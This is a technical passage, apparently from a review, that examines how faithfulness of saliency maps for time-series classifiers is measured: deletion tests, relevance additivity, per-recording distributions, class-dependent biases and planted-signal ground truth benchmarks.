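The 15% rule is also biased because it keeps the tests in which the maps do well. A data set could therefore have respectable averages even if every method is close to chance on it under most replacement values. Reporting the discarded results as well would be safer.

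### Do the sizes of the relevances mean anything?

All these scores use relevance only to decide what to delete and in what order. But a reader of a saliency map will naturally take a point with a relevance of 0.2 to matter twice as much as one with 0.1. Baer and colleagues describe this proportionality as the basic assumption of deletion tests, although a ranking score requires only that the order be right.

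Turbé and colleagues check the sizes with two quantities. The time information content index (TIC) is the share of the positive relevance that belongs to the deleted points:

TIC(k) = relevance of the top k points / total positive relevance

Here k is a percentage of the positive points. The adjusted score drop compares the fall in the output so far with the fall after all the positive points have gone:

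S_A(k) = (S(X) − S(X̄ₖ)) / (S(X) − S(X̄₁₀₀))

If the relevances are additive, the two should be equal. Let P be the total positive relevance, N the total negative relevance, φ₀ the output when the input contains no information, and Pₖ the relevance of the top k points. The outputs are then

- S(X) = φ₀ + P + N for the intact recording
- S(X̄ₖ) = φ₀ + (P − Pₖ) + N after deleting the top k
- S(X̄₁₀₀) = φ₀ + N after deleting all the positive points

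Subtracting gives S(X) − S(X̄ₖ) = Pₖ and S(X) − S(X̄₁₀₀) = P. So S_A(k) = Pₖ/P, which is the TIC, and a plot of S_A against the TIC should be a straight line with a slope of 1. If removing half the positive relevance causes three quarters of the output's total fall, the curve is above the line, and Turbé and colleagues conclude that the method underestimated the relevance of the deleted points. If the curve is below the line, they conclude that the method overestimated it.

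None of the six methods followed the line, and their departures from it varied with the network and the data. Turbé and colleagues infer that relevance is more like a ranking than a measurement. In their example, a point with a relevance of 0.1 may not account for 10% of a total score of 1, but it should matter more than a point with a relevance of 0.05.

### Why a correct map can leave the line

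The derivation has a gap. The methods are designed so that the relevances add up, at least approximately, to the output for the intact recording, but the other two equations also require the same relevances to describe the output after some points are removed. That holds only if the points don't interact.

We can treat each of the two bumps as a single unit. When either bump is enough, the first to join raises the output by 0.8 and the second adds nothing. When both are required, the first adds nothing and the second raises the output by 0.8. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so each bump gets 0.4 in either case, and the two models have the same exact Shapley map. Deleting A removes half the relevance in both, so the TIC is 0.5. But the adjusted drop is 0 when either bump is enough and 1 when both are required. The first model's curve is therefore far below the line and the second's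 is far above it, although neither map contains an error.

Using probabilities creates interactions even in a simple model. Suppose three equal pieces of evidence each add 2 to a raw score, and the logistic function converts the total of 6 into a probability of 0.998. By symmetry, each piece should get a third of the relevance. Deleting one piece lowers the probability only to 0.982, deleting two lowers it to 0.881, and deleting all three lowers it to 0.5. The adjusted drop is therefore 0.03 rather than 0.33 after one deletion, and 0.23 rather than 0.67 after two. Any confident classifier that adds up evidence in this way will produce a curve well below the line.

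A third cause is that four of the six methods measured relevance against the average recording, while the test replaces points with random noise. The model's response can therefore differ from what the relevances predict, even if the model is additive, with no interactions between time steps.

We should expect the plots to depart from the line for most neural networks, even with exact Shapley values, so the departure doesn't show that the methods got the sizes of the relevance scores wrong. A reader still can't assume that deleting 10% of the relevance will remove 10% of the prediction.

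To test whether interactions are responsible, an evaluator can delete two segments separately and then together. If the joint fall in the output exceeds the sum of the separate falls, either segment can substitute for the other. If it is smaller, the model needs both segments, so their effects overlap. For the two bumps, the joint fall minus the sum of the separate falls is +0.8 when either bump is enough and −0.8 when the model needs both. Testing every pair of points in a 3,000-point recording would take about 4.5 million joint deletions, whereas testing every pair of 20 segments would take 190.

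## What do averages over samples and classes hide?

A published AUC or F1-style score is usually an average over hundreds or thousands of recordings. That suits a researcher who is choosing an explanation method, but a doctor looking at one patient's ECG needs to know whether the map of that recording is faithful. In *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024) show that an average can hide large differences between recordings. They deleted the top 15% of the points that DeepSHAP marked as positive in synthetic recordings with planted waves, and the normalised score drop averaged 0.66. In two of the four recordings they print, the drop is large and the marked points cluster in the planted wave. In the other two, there is almost no drop and the marked points are scattered over the whole series.

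A mean of 0.66 could come from a method that does moderately well on every recording, or from one that does perfectly on two thirds of them and fails on the rest. A confidence interval doesn't distinguish these cases, because it describes how precisely we know the mean. Even if the drops have a standard deviation of 0.4, a test on 10,000 recordings estimates the mean to within about 0.01.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) had found the same pattern in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. On 10,000 small photographs, the intervals around the mean scores were very tight, but scores for single images varied widely. They also used Krippendorff's alpha to measure whether a score ranks explanation methods in the same order from one image to the next. Alpha is 1 if the order never changes and 0 if it is no more consistent than chance. The highest value in the study was 0.48, or 0.37 without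 an edge detector that was included as a fifth "method". Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. So the method with the best average was often not the best for an individual image. They tested only one network and offer this as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as a general result.

### The shape of the distribution

Wei and colleagues therefore plot the drops of all the recordings. They draw a smoothed histogram at each of ten deletion levels, from 5% to 95% of the positive points, and stack the ten curves in a ridge-line plot. A dependable method has a tall peak near 1 with a thin tail to the left, even at low deletion levels. A peak near 0 means that deletion barely affects most recordings. Two separate peaks suggest that the method works on some recordings and fails on others.

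They summarise these shapes with two standard statistics. If mᵢ is the average of (drop − mean drop)ⁱ over the recordings, then

skewness = m₃ / m₂^(3/2)

excess kurtosis = m₄ / m₂² − 3

Skewness is negative when the longer tail is on the left, which happens when most drops are near 1 and a few are small. Excess kurtosis is 0 for the bell curve and positive for distributions with a sharper peak and heavier tails. Wei and colleagues look for strongly negative skewness and high kurtosis, and their example of a dependable method has a skewness of −6.00 and a kurtosis of 36.75. They turn each statistic into a single score by rescaling its values to a range from 0 to 1, plotting them against the deletion level and taking the area under the curve. They subtract the area for skewness from 1 so that higher is better for both scores.

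For a Transformer trained on the synthetic data, DeepSHAP ranked first on the top AUC, the F1-style score and both new scores. Shapley Value Sampling and DeepLIFT nearly matched it on the two averages but fell well behind on the new scores, because their drops clustered near 1 only after more points had been removed. Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison on 20 public data sets, with 2 to 10 classes and recordings of 8 to 1,024 time steps. On both kinds of score, DeepSHAP did best for CNNs, and Shapley Value Sampling did best for Bi-LSTMs and Transformers. Methods with a good average usually, but not always, had a good distribution.

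The kurtosis score has a serious weakness because it is high for any sharp peak in the distribution of drops, even a peak at zero. In a further test on the synthetic data, with and without added noise, KernelSHAP had the lowest average scores and the lowest skewness score of the six methods. Yet its drops cluster tightly around zero, so its kurtosis score was 0.97 for the CNN and 0.99 for the Bi-LSTM, ahead of Shapley Value Sampling at 0.76 and 0.65. Wei and colleagues rescaled these scores so that the best of the six methods gets 1 and the worst gets 0. They point out the weakness of kurtosis and advise looking at the new scores only for methods with a satisfactory average.

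That advice doesn't remove the whole problem. Both statistics divide by the spread of the drops, so neither can measure how large the spread is. Four invented sets of 100 recordings show the effect:

| Drops | Mean | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | Recordings with a drop below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 at 0.95, 10 at 0.05 | 0.86 | −2.67 | 5.11 | 10 |
| 90 at 0.10, 10 at 0.01 | 0.09 | −2.67 | 5.11 | 100 |
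| 10 at 0.95, 90 at 0.05 | 0.14 | 2.67 | 5.11 | 90 |
| Evenly spread from 0.90 to 1 | 0.95 | 0 | −1.20 | 0 |

The last row describes the best method by far, since every recording loses at least 90% of its original probability. Yet it does worse on both statistics than the first row, where the method fails on a tenth of the recordings. Checking the average first would rule out the second and third rows, but would still rank the first row above the last. The share of recordings with a small drop, in the last column, is easier to understand and puts the four rows in a sensible order.

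### When the recording causes the small drop

A correct map can still produce a small drop. Wei and colleagues note that the drop also depends on how close the recording is to the decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another. Suppose again that a two-class network adds up evidence and applies the logistic function, and that a map correctly identifies a piece of evidence worth 2 in each of two recordings. If the evidence in the first recording totals 5, deleting that piece lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.953, a relative drop of 0.04. If the evidence in the second totals 1, deleting the piece lowers the probability from 0.731 to 0.269, a relative drop of 0.63.

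Dividing by the original probability adds another distortion. When deletion raises a probability that was low to begin with, the drop can be a large negative number. The test follows the class that the network predicted, which has a probability of at least 1/C when there are C classes, so the drop can't fall below 1 − C. This limit is −1 for two classes but −6 for the seven classes of ElectricDevices. If a recording there starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.9, its drop is −3.5, enough to cancel four other recordings with drops of 0.875. (If an evaluator explained a class that the network had thought very unlikely, there would be no lower limit at all.)

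High confidence can distort scores that also delete the least relevant points first. On the photographs that Tomsett and colleagues used, maps with negative relevance did worse than a random order when the least relevant points were deleted first. The network's confidence was above 0.99 for 59% of the images. When the researchers kept only the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, the same maps did better than random, probably because deleting evidence against a class can barely raise a probability that is already close to 1. The degradation score gives maps credit for identifying such evidence, but it can give them little credit when the network is very confident.

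Wei and colleagues tested how much the decision boundary matters by training a network whose probabilities reflect the distance from it. In their synthetic data, the label depends on whether the sum of two frequencies, which ranges from 20 to 100, is above or below 60. They rescaled this sum to between 0 and 1 and added a term to the training objective that pulls the predicted probability towards the rescaled value. A recording with a sum of 40 should then get a probability of 0.25 for the upper class and 0.75 for the lower one. They call this calibration, although the word normally means that a network's predictions are correct as often as its probabilities imply. Every recording with a sum of 40 belongs to the lower class, so a network calibrated in the usual sense would give that class a probability near 1.

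With the new network, the drops clustered more tightly near 1, and the ranking of the explanation methods didn't change. Wei and colleagues conclude that their framework ranks the methods correctly however sensitive the recordings are. The unchanged ranking gives some support for comparing methods on one network, since every method is tested on the same recordings. But the retrained network may use different evidence, and the experiment doesn't identify which small drops on the original network were caused by poor maps. The doctor with one ECG therefore still can't tell whether a small drop means the map is poor.

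A more direct approach is to compare a map's score with the best score that any map could get on the same input. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, did this for the AOPC scores of language models. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the best attainable score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. The limits also varied from review to review. Their correction is

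normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Finding the exact limits means trying every order of deletion, and 12 words can be deleted in about 479 million orders. Edin and colleagues therefore keep only the B most promising partial orders at each step, which takes about B × N² runs of the model for N words. A B of 5 was enough for most of their data, but one collection of news texts needed 1,000. For a time series with 3,000 points, a B of 5 would take 45 million runs per recording, compared with 2,000 if the recording were divided into 20 segments.

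The correction also fails when no order of deletion changes the output much, which is where a doctor would most want it. The highest and lowest scores are then almost equal, and dividing by the difference between them makes the result meaningless. An evaluator should report such a recording as untestable with that replacement value.

### When the replacement looks like one of the classes

For the best methods in Wei and colleagues' plots, most drops are near 1. In a two-class problem, this means the network has become almost certain of the other class. If deletion only removed evidence and both classes were equally common, a well-trained network would end up undecided, at about 0.5, so the drop would be at most about 0.5. The larger drops may occur because the test deletes only positive points, which leaves any evidence for the other class in place. The network may also treat the replacement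 values themselves as a sign of one class.

Suppose a two-class network assigns a fully replaced recording to class B with a probability of 0.95, and a map marks every point as positive, so that the test eventually replaces them all. If a class-B recording starts with a probability of 0.95 for its own class, it also ends at 0.95, so its relative drop is 0 however the map ranked its points. A class-A recording that starts at 0.95 for its own class ends at 0.05, a relative drop of 0.947. With equal numbers of both, the average final drop is 0.474, which describes neither class. With the same network and maps of the same quality, the average is 0.853 if 90% of the recordings belong to class A and 0.095 if 10% do.

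A ridge-line plot of these drops would have two peaks, which Wei and colleagues interpret as a sign that an explanation method succeeds on some recordings and fails on others. But their plots combine the classes, so two peaks could also come from a difference between classes. Plotting each class separately would show whether they do.

The degradation score doesn't solve the problem. For a class-B recording, the probability starts and ends at 0.95 under both deletion orders, and if it never drops in between, even a perfect map scores 0.

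### How large are the gaps on real data?

Baer and colleagues looked for such effects in four public data sets. FordA, FordB and Wafer have two classes each, and ElectricDevices has seven. They trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each data set and applied five explanation methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP and Feature Occlusion. They took 300 test recordings per class and always explained the predicted class. They deleted up to half of each recording in steps of 2%.

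They ran the test with six kinds of replacement:

- zeros;
- the mean of the neighbouring readings;
- noise with the recording's own mean and spread;
- random values between the recording's lowest and highest reading;
- readings with their sign flipped;
- readings subtracted from the recording's maximum.

They also tried nine constants from −2 to 2.

To expose differences between classes, they subtract a penalty from the average degradation score:

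DS_c = DS − α × Δ

For two classes, Δ is half the absolute difference between the average scores of the classes, and α, which sets the strength of the penalty, is 1 in their experiments. For C classes, the formula is

Δ = (1 / (C(C − 1))) × Σ |DSᵢ − DSⱼ|, summed over all pairs of classes

If one class scores a perfect 1 and the other scores 0, the average is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.5, so the class-adjusted score is 0.

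For two equally large classes and an α of 1, the formula has a simple meaning. Subtracting half the difference between two numbers from their average always gives the smaller number, so the class-adjusted score is just the score of the worse class. This makes it possible to work out both class scores from the published results. For Feature Occlusion with zeros as the replacement, they are, apart from rounding:

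| Network | Data | Average score | Worse class | Better class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | FordA | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.255 |
| ResNet | FordB | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.106 |
| ResNet | Wafer | 0.138 | 0.013 | 0.263 |
| InceptionTime | FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| InceptionTime | FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| InceptionTime | Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |

In every row, one class accounts for nearly the whole average and the other scores close to zero. The widest gap across the six kinds of replacement is 0.58, for Feature Occlusion on Wafer with the ResNet and neighbouring means. The adjustment has less effect on ElectricDevices, where it lowers the highest InceptionTime score from 0.290 to 0.229.

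Baer and colleagues observe that the replacements with the highest averages tend to have the largest gaps between classes. This is partly arithmetic, because if one class's score stays at zero, the average is half the other class's score, and any increase in the average widens the gap by twice as much.

### Is the map or the test at fault?

A class could score near zero because its maps are poor or because deletion hardly affects it. The results for all five methods on FordB help to tell these apart. These are for InceptionTime with neighbouring means, and again the class scores follow from the published averages:

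| Method | Average score | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | −0.071 | 0.016 | −0.158 | −0.158 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.070 | −0.006 | −0.134 | −0.134 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.081 | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.013 | 0.167 | 0.013 |
| Feature Occlusion | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.190 | 0.014 |

The five methods' scores differ widely on class 1 but are about the same on class 0. Baer and colleagues report that the scores of single class-0 recordings also cluster tightly around zero. It is more likely that these replacements hardly lower the network's confidence in class 0, whichever points they overwrite, than that five such different methods fail equally on one class. If so, the ranking by average score reflects only differences on class 1.

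Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks have learned to associate certain replacement values with certain classes. Their results for constants fit this idea. On FordB, again with InceptionTime and Feature Occlusion, the class-adjusted score is 0.039 for a constant of 0.5, 0.015 for zero and −0.074 for −1.5. Another possible reason is that one class has no distinctive feature to delete. In FordA, for example, a network can recognise the normal class by the absence of the anomaly, and the anomaly is still absent after readings are overwritten.

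Some gaps between classes may still come from the maps. In experiments on synthetic data, Baer, Grau and colleagues found class gaps in both deletion scores and scores that compare maps with the planted region (*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, 2025). The two kinds of score often favoured opposite classes.

### What the adjustment repairs

The class-adjusted score prevents a strong result on one class from hiding a weak result on the other. It needs no further deletions, and the same penalty can be applied to the top AUC or any other average. But it doesn't make the test more sensitive to the weak class. On FordB, GradientSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Feature Occlusion get practically the same class-adjusted score, because the test can distinguish them on only one class and the score discards that class.

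The penalty also ignores what causes the gap between classes. A method whose maps are worse for one class is penalized as much as a method whose maps are equally good for both but whose replacement value happens to resemble one class.

Baer and colleagues recommend the adjustment especially for data sets with classes of unequal size, but the formula can give strange results for such data. In the Wafer test set, 89% of the recordings belong to one class and 11% to the other. Suppose an evaluator used the whole test set and the class scores were still 0.016 and 0.540. If the larger class had the higher score, the average would be 0.483 and the adjusted score 0.221, which seems acceptable even though one class scores close to zero. If the smaller class had the higher score, the average would be 0.073 and the adjusted score −0.189. A negative score is supposed to mean that the maps are worse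 than a random order or inconsistent between classes, but −0.189 is lower than the score of either class. Weighting both classes equally in the average avoids this, and Baer and colleagues did so in effect by sampling 300 recordings from each.

With many classes, the penalty can be too weak. If six of seven classes score 0.3 and the seventh scores 0, the average is 0.257 and the penalty only 0.043. It is hard to tell from the adjusted score of 0.214 that the test failed on an entire class, but a list of the seven class scores would show it. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over pairs may understate the effect on ElectricDevices.

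Before testing any maps, an evaluator can check for the problem by giving the network fully replaced recordings and seeing which class it predicts. If it nearly always predicts the same class, deletion scores for that class will be weak evidence about the maps. Baer and colleagues suggest testing each recording with several replacements that push the network towards different classes. Deletion could then lower the probability of any class, but part of the drop would still come from evidence the replacement added for another class.

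## Can known signal regions serve as ground truth?

Researchers can control where the evidence is by generating background noise and adding the signal that determines the class in a region they choose, called the planted region. They then train a network on this data and check whether its saliency maps mark the planted region. This seems to provide the ground truth that deletion tests lack.

### Scoring the overlap

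Precision is the share of the marked points that lie in the planted region, and recall is the share of the region that the map marks. Suppose a series has 20 steps, the region covers five of them, and a map marks four steps, three of them inside the region. Precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.6. The ordinary F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.667

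The ordinary F1 score compares two sets of points without running the network. Despite the similar name, it has little in common with the F1-style deletion score, which needs no planted region and can't exceed 0.5.

The ordinary F1 also depends on where an evaluator draws the line between marked and unmarked points. To avoid choosing one cut-off, an evaluator can try them all, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve (AUC-PR). A random map has an expected area roughly equal to the region's share of the series, so large regions make every map look good. Baer and colleagues correct for this in their study of synthetic data:

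AUC-PR′ = (AUC-PR − share) / (1 − share)

The rescaled score is about 0 for a random map and 1 for a perfect one. An area of 0.7 becomes 0.625 if the region covers 20% of the series and 0.5 if it covers 40%.

A high overlap score is evidence of fidelity only if the network used the planted region. A simple filter that marks wherever a series departs from the background noise would get a high score without using a network, much as an edge detector produces convincing imitations of saliency maps for photographs.

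### The benchmark of Ismail and colleagues

In 2020, Ismail and colleagues published what they describe as the first systematic benchmark of this kind for time series with many channels. Each series has 50 channels and 50 time steps, or 2,500 points. They generated the background with seven processes, including independent random values, noisy sine waves, and series in which each value depends on earlier ones. They combined each process with ten ways of placing the signal, for a total of 70 data sets.

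In most of these data sets, 1 is added to every point in the region for one class and subtracted for the other. The region may be a box covering more than 35% of the points, a box covering less than 10%, or a strip of a few time steps or a few channels covering less than 5%. It may stay in the same place or move from series to series. In two of the ten designs, the position of the signal determines the class.

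They applied ten explanation methods to four kinds of network and reported results for networks with an accuracy above 95%. For each map, they masked the top-ranked points that together held 10% of the total relevance, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. They replaced the masked points with new values drawn from the process that generated the background, which they could do only because they knew that process.

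Redrawing masked points from the background noise can still cause a distribution shift, although Ismail and colleagues say it avoids one. If the noise is independent, each redrawn point looks exactly like background. But masking half of a planted box leaves half a box, and no series in the training data contained one.

At each masking level they measured the network's accuracy, along with two weighted scores:

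weighted precision = relevance of marked planted points / relevance of all marked points

weighted recall = relevance of marked planted points / relevance of all planted points

Weighting points by relevance reflects that a map's top point may have many times the relevance of its tenth, but it changes what recall measures. Suppose a region has ten points and a map gives relevance to only one of them. Once that point is marked, ordinary recall is 0.1 but weighted recall is 1, because the nine missed points have zero relevance and add nothing to the denominator.

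In most cases, the methods that caused the steepest falls in model accuracy in the benchmark's deletion tests had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall didn't identify the most accurate maps.

This could be partly because the methods usually found the right time steps but marked almost every channel at those steps. Suppose the signal is present in 15 of the 50 channels. Masking all 50 at a time step removes all the evidence there, so the model's accuracy falls sharply. Including the 35 channels without signal does no harm because masking them only replaces background noise with more noise. But if the map gives all 50 channels equal relevance, its precision is only 0.3.

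The masking levels may also contribute, because each is defined as a share of the relevance rather than a number of points. The first level masks 250 points if a map spreads its relevance evenly, but might mask only five if the map has a few very high values. The even map can therefore cause a larger fall in accuracy at the same level without ranking the points any better.

Ismail and colleagues report results for a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which applies filters across long stretches of a series. The last row applies their own correction, Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR), to plain gradients. TSR calculates the importance of each time step, then of each channel, and multiplies the two. "Overlap" is the area under precision and recall, and higher is better. "Accuracy" is the area under the accuracy curve, and a lower value means accuracy falls faster.

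| Method | Middle box, overlap | Middle box, accuracy | Moving box, overlap | Moving box, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.331 | 64.90 | 0.225 | 95.35 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 94.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 64.00 | 0.241 | 92.90 |
| Gradients with TSR | 0.399 | 62.20 | 0.335 | 84.00 |

For the middle box, the first three methods rank in exactly opposite order on the two scores. SmoothGrad causes the fastest fall in accuracy and has the lowest overlap, while DeepSHAP causes the slowest fall and has the highest overlap. This pattern does not hold for the moving box, where plain gradients do worst on both scores. TSR does best on both scores in both data sets. A steep fall in accuracy is therefore unreliable evidence of good overlap, although the two can occur together.

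The type of network affected precision and recall more than the explanation method did. For a standard recurrent network, masking based on any of the saliency maps was hardly distinguishable from random masking.

### Does a network need the whole region?

Turbé and colleagues object that overlap scores are valid only if the network uses all of the planted signal and nothing else. The network might need only part of the signal, and it might also use readings outside the region. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge the first possibility, which is one reason they mask points as well as measuring overlap.

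A network can ignore most of their largest box and still classify accurately. The box contains more than 875 points, each shifted up or down by 1 depending on the class, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier could add up k fixed points from the box and choose the class by the sign of the total. Its error rate would be Φ(−√k), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It would be wrong 2.3% of the time with four points and 0.13% of the time with nine.

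A faithful map of the nine-point classifier would mark about 1% of the region, so its ordinary recall would be about 0.01. A real network probably averages many more points, but the task doesn't require it to.

Precision is more trustworthy here than recall. If the background is independent of the class, a network that classifies new series well probably doesn't rely on background points, so relevance there suggests that the map is wrong. But a network might measure the height of a box by comparing it with the readings beside it, and a faithful map would then mark those readings too.

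The artificial web-traffic data of Early and colleagues contain a more visible example. Each series has 1,008 time points and belongs to a normal class or to one of nine classes, each with its own planted pattern. For the "cutoff" pattern, their best model mainly marks the start and end of the planted stretch. This is a sensible way to recognise a cutoff, but a score that counts the whole stretch as the correct answer would penalise it.

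Early and colleagues measured overlap with NDCG@n, which gives credit for each planted point among the top n, and more credit for higher ranks. Series from the normal class have no planted pattern, so their maps have no region to be compared with.

### A task that requires two waves

Turbé and colleagues also criticise the 2020 benchmark because a constant shift lets a network classify a series without learning how it develops over time. Their own, harder synthetic task uses recordings with six channels of 500 time steps, each containing a slow sine wave. In two randomly chosen channels, they add a faster sine wave that lasts 100 steps and starts at a random position. Each of the other four channels has a 50% chance of containing a square wave as a distraction.

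The two short waves have whole-number frequencies from 10 to 50, and the class depends on whether the sum of these frequencies is at least 60. The network therefore has to find both waves, estimate their frequencies, and combine the estimates.

This answers the complaint about constant shifts but only partly answers the objection about unused signal. If one wave has a frequency of 50, the sum is at least 60 whatever the other one is, so a network could classify the recording from that wave alone. If one has a frequency of 10, the sum reaches 60 only when the other is 50. A classifier that used only one of the waves could be right 75% of the time. A network with higher accuracy must use both waves for some recordings, but not necessarily for all of them.

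The model doesn't need the full length of a wave either. With 2 milliseconds between steps, a wave at 50 cycles per second repeats every ten steps, so the planted stretch of 100 steps contains ten cycles. Two or three cycles could be enough to estimate the frequency, so a map that marked 25 of the 100 steps might be completely faithful.

Turbé and colleagues used these data mainly to compare explanation methods by deletion score, and report that the results agree with those on real recordings. This comparison doesn't require the network to rely on the full planted region, but calculating recall on the same data means assuming that it does, an assumption Turbé and colleagues rejected.

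### When deletion and overlap favour opposite classes

If both kinds of score measured the same quality, they would at least agree on which class has the better maps. Baer and colleagues tested this on eight synthetic two-class data sets. Each series has one channel of 150 time steps and consists of standard normal noise with one pattern planted at a random position. The pattern is a constant shift in level, a smooth pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend.

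For each pattern they made two data sets:

- In the amplitude version, the pattern lasts 60 steps and is twice as large in class 1 as in class 0.
- In the length version, the pattern has the same amplitude in both classes but lasts 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1.

They trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on 1,000 series per data set. Test accuracy was at least 90%, except for InceptionTime on the amplitude version of the pulse, where it was 72%. They used plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Feature Occlusion to explain the predictions for 300 test series, and scored every map with both AUC-PR′ and the degradation score. For the degradation score, they replaced one step at a time with zero or with standard normal noise, and stopped once they had replaced as many steps as the planted region contains.

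The overlap score was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight data sets, and the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six, so the two scores ranked the classes in opposite orders in at least five data sets.

Baer and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between the two scores for individual series and averaged them for each data set and class. The correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, so a map with high overlap was only slightly more likely than others to have a high deletion score, and in some cases less likely.

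These results combine both networks, which hides a large difference between them. The next table shows each network separately for the six data sets without level shifts. It averages the published scores over the three explanation methods and, for deletion, over both kinds of replacement. Each cell gives the score for class 0, then class 1.

| Data set | ResNet, overlap | ResNet, deletion | InceptionTime, overlap | InceptionTime, deletion |
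|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse, amplitude | 0.19 / 0.29 | 0.54 / −0.08 | 0.42 / 0.64 | 0.27 / 0.02 |
| Sine, amplitude | 0.23 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 0.07 | 0.20 / 0.63 | 0.37 / 0.43 |
| Trend, amplitude | 0.09 / 0.15 | 0.43 / −0.04 | 0.34 / 0.49 | 0.14 / 0.41 |
| Pulse, length | 0.19 / 0.28 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.25 / 0.67 | 0.12 / 0.42 |
| Sine, length | 0.24 / 0.33 | 0.56 / −0.01 | 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.26 / 0.34 |
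| Trend, length | −0.01 / 0.03 | 0.17 / −0.08 | 0.22 / 0.29 | 0.16 / 0.14 |

Most of the contradiction between the two scores comes from the ResNet, where they favour opposite classes in all six data sets. On InceptionTime, they favour the same class in four of the six. Of the two exceptions, one is the data set that InceptionTime did not learn well, and the other has a gap of only 0.02 in the deletion score.

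### Which score is wrong?

The deletion score may be at fault. The ResNet's maps for class 1 overlap the planted region better than its maps for class 0, yet the deletion scores for the class 1 maps are all close to zero. Class 1 has the larger or longer pattern, so the network is unlikely to ignore it. More likely, the ResNet tends to assign damaged series to class 1, as Baer and colleagues suspect some networks do on real data. They don't report how the networks in the synthetic study classify fully overwritten series, so this remains a guess.

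The replacement values are also not fully neutral. Baer and colleagues rescale each series to a mean of zero before training, so a zero stands for the average of the series, including the planted pattern. If a level shift of height 2 covers 60 of the 150 steps and the background is at 0, the series averages about 0.8. Replacing a point in the pattern with zero then lowers it from 2 to 0.8 on the original scale, so 40% of the shift remains even after every point in the pattern has been replaced.

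The overlap score may also be at fault, because the planted region may not contain the evidence the network uses. In the length data sets, the 30-step pattern of class 0 can look the same as part of a 60-step pattern from class 1, except that it stops early. The noise where a longer pattern would have continued is therefore part of the evidence for class 0, but it lies outside the planted region. A faithful map that marked this noise would lose precision. Deletion can't detect this evidence either, since replacing noise with more noise leaves the pattern just as short.

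Baer and colleagues raise a similar concern about level shifts. The maps seem to highlight mainly the points where the level changes, as Early and colleagues found for cutoffs, and this lowers their overlap with the full region. Neither explanation is complete, because the overlap score also favours class 1 for pulses, sine waves and trends that have the same length in both classes.

Baer and colleagues lean towards a third reading, in which overlap scores measure whether a map locates the pattern that distinguishes the classes, while deletion scores measure how sensitive the network is to the marked points. They warn researchers against substituting one for the other.

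That advice is sound, but it doesn't settle which score better measures fidelity. Deletion is closer to the right test because it at least involves the network, though overlap uses a more reliable reference. The difference between the two networks suggests that much of the problem comes from the ResNet's reaction to damaged series, so merely calling the scores "different" may understate deletion's faults in this case.

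Before scoring any maps, an evaluator can check whether a network uses the planted region. The evaluator first redraws the background noise many times while leaving the pattern in place. If the output hardly changes, the network depends little on the particular background. The evaluator then replaces the whole pattern with new background noise. If the output changes greatly, the network depends on the pattern. Precision is a fair test of maps for a network that meets both conditions, but recall still isn't, because the network may need only part of the pattern.

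### Building a classifier with known inputs

Even when researchers plant the signal in the data, they don't know how the network reaches its decisions. Guidotti (2021), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, instead generates synthetic transparent classifiers, for which the correct explanation is known by design. He argues that checking whether an explanation leads to the same decision as the model isn't enough, because the explanation can still give reasons different from the model's.

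In *Evaluation of Local Model-Agnostic Explanations Using Ground Truth*, Akhavan Rahnama, Butepage and colleagues (2021) instead use two standard models that are simple enough to decompose, logistic regression and naive Bayes, to test SHAP and LIME. LIME explains a model's output for one input by fitting a simple model to its outputs for similar inputs.

For a time series, logistic regression multiplies each reading xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability. If every weight outside steps 41 to 60 is zero, any relevance a saliency map assigns outside those steps is certainly wrong. Planting a signal in a known region doesn't provide this certainty, because a trained network may use readings outside that region.

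Even a fully known model doesn't always have a single correct saliency map. For a weighted sum, plain gradients rank the readings by their weights, while Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline ranks them by how much they contribute to the total. An evaluator has to choose one of these rankings as the ground truth, which will favour some methods over others.

Explanation methods that work on simple classifiers may also fail on deep networks, which have to be trained and can combine readings in complicated ways. A compromise is to train an ordinary network with some input channels disconnected. The evaluator then knows that any relevance assigned to those channels is false, although the correct relevances in the others remain unknown. This would be a particularly good test for the failure Ismail and colleagues found, in which maps mark almost every channel at an important time step.

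### Signals without a location

Some signals have no specific location in time. Suppose a machine hums at 10 cycles per second when it is healthy and at 12 when it is faulty. The evidence spans the whole recording, so the planted region does too. Every map, even a random one, then has a precision of 1. AUC-PR′ is undefined, because its formula divides by one minus the region's share of the recording, and that difference is zero.

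Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, compared the two kinds of signal directly. They ran ten experiments on simulated single-channel series. In four, the class depended on whether a short distinctive stretch appeared at the beginning, in the middle, at the end or at a random position. In the other six, it depended on the frequency, phase or amplitude of the series' sine waves. They call these wave properties latent features because they describe how a series arises rather than what happens at a particular time.

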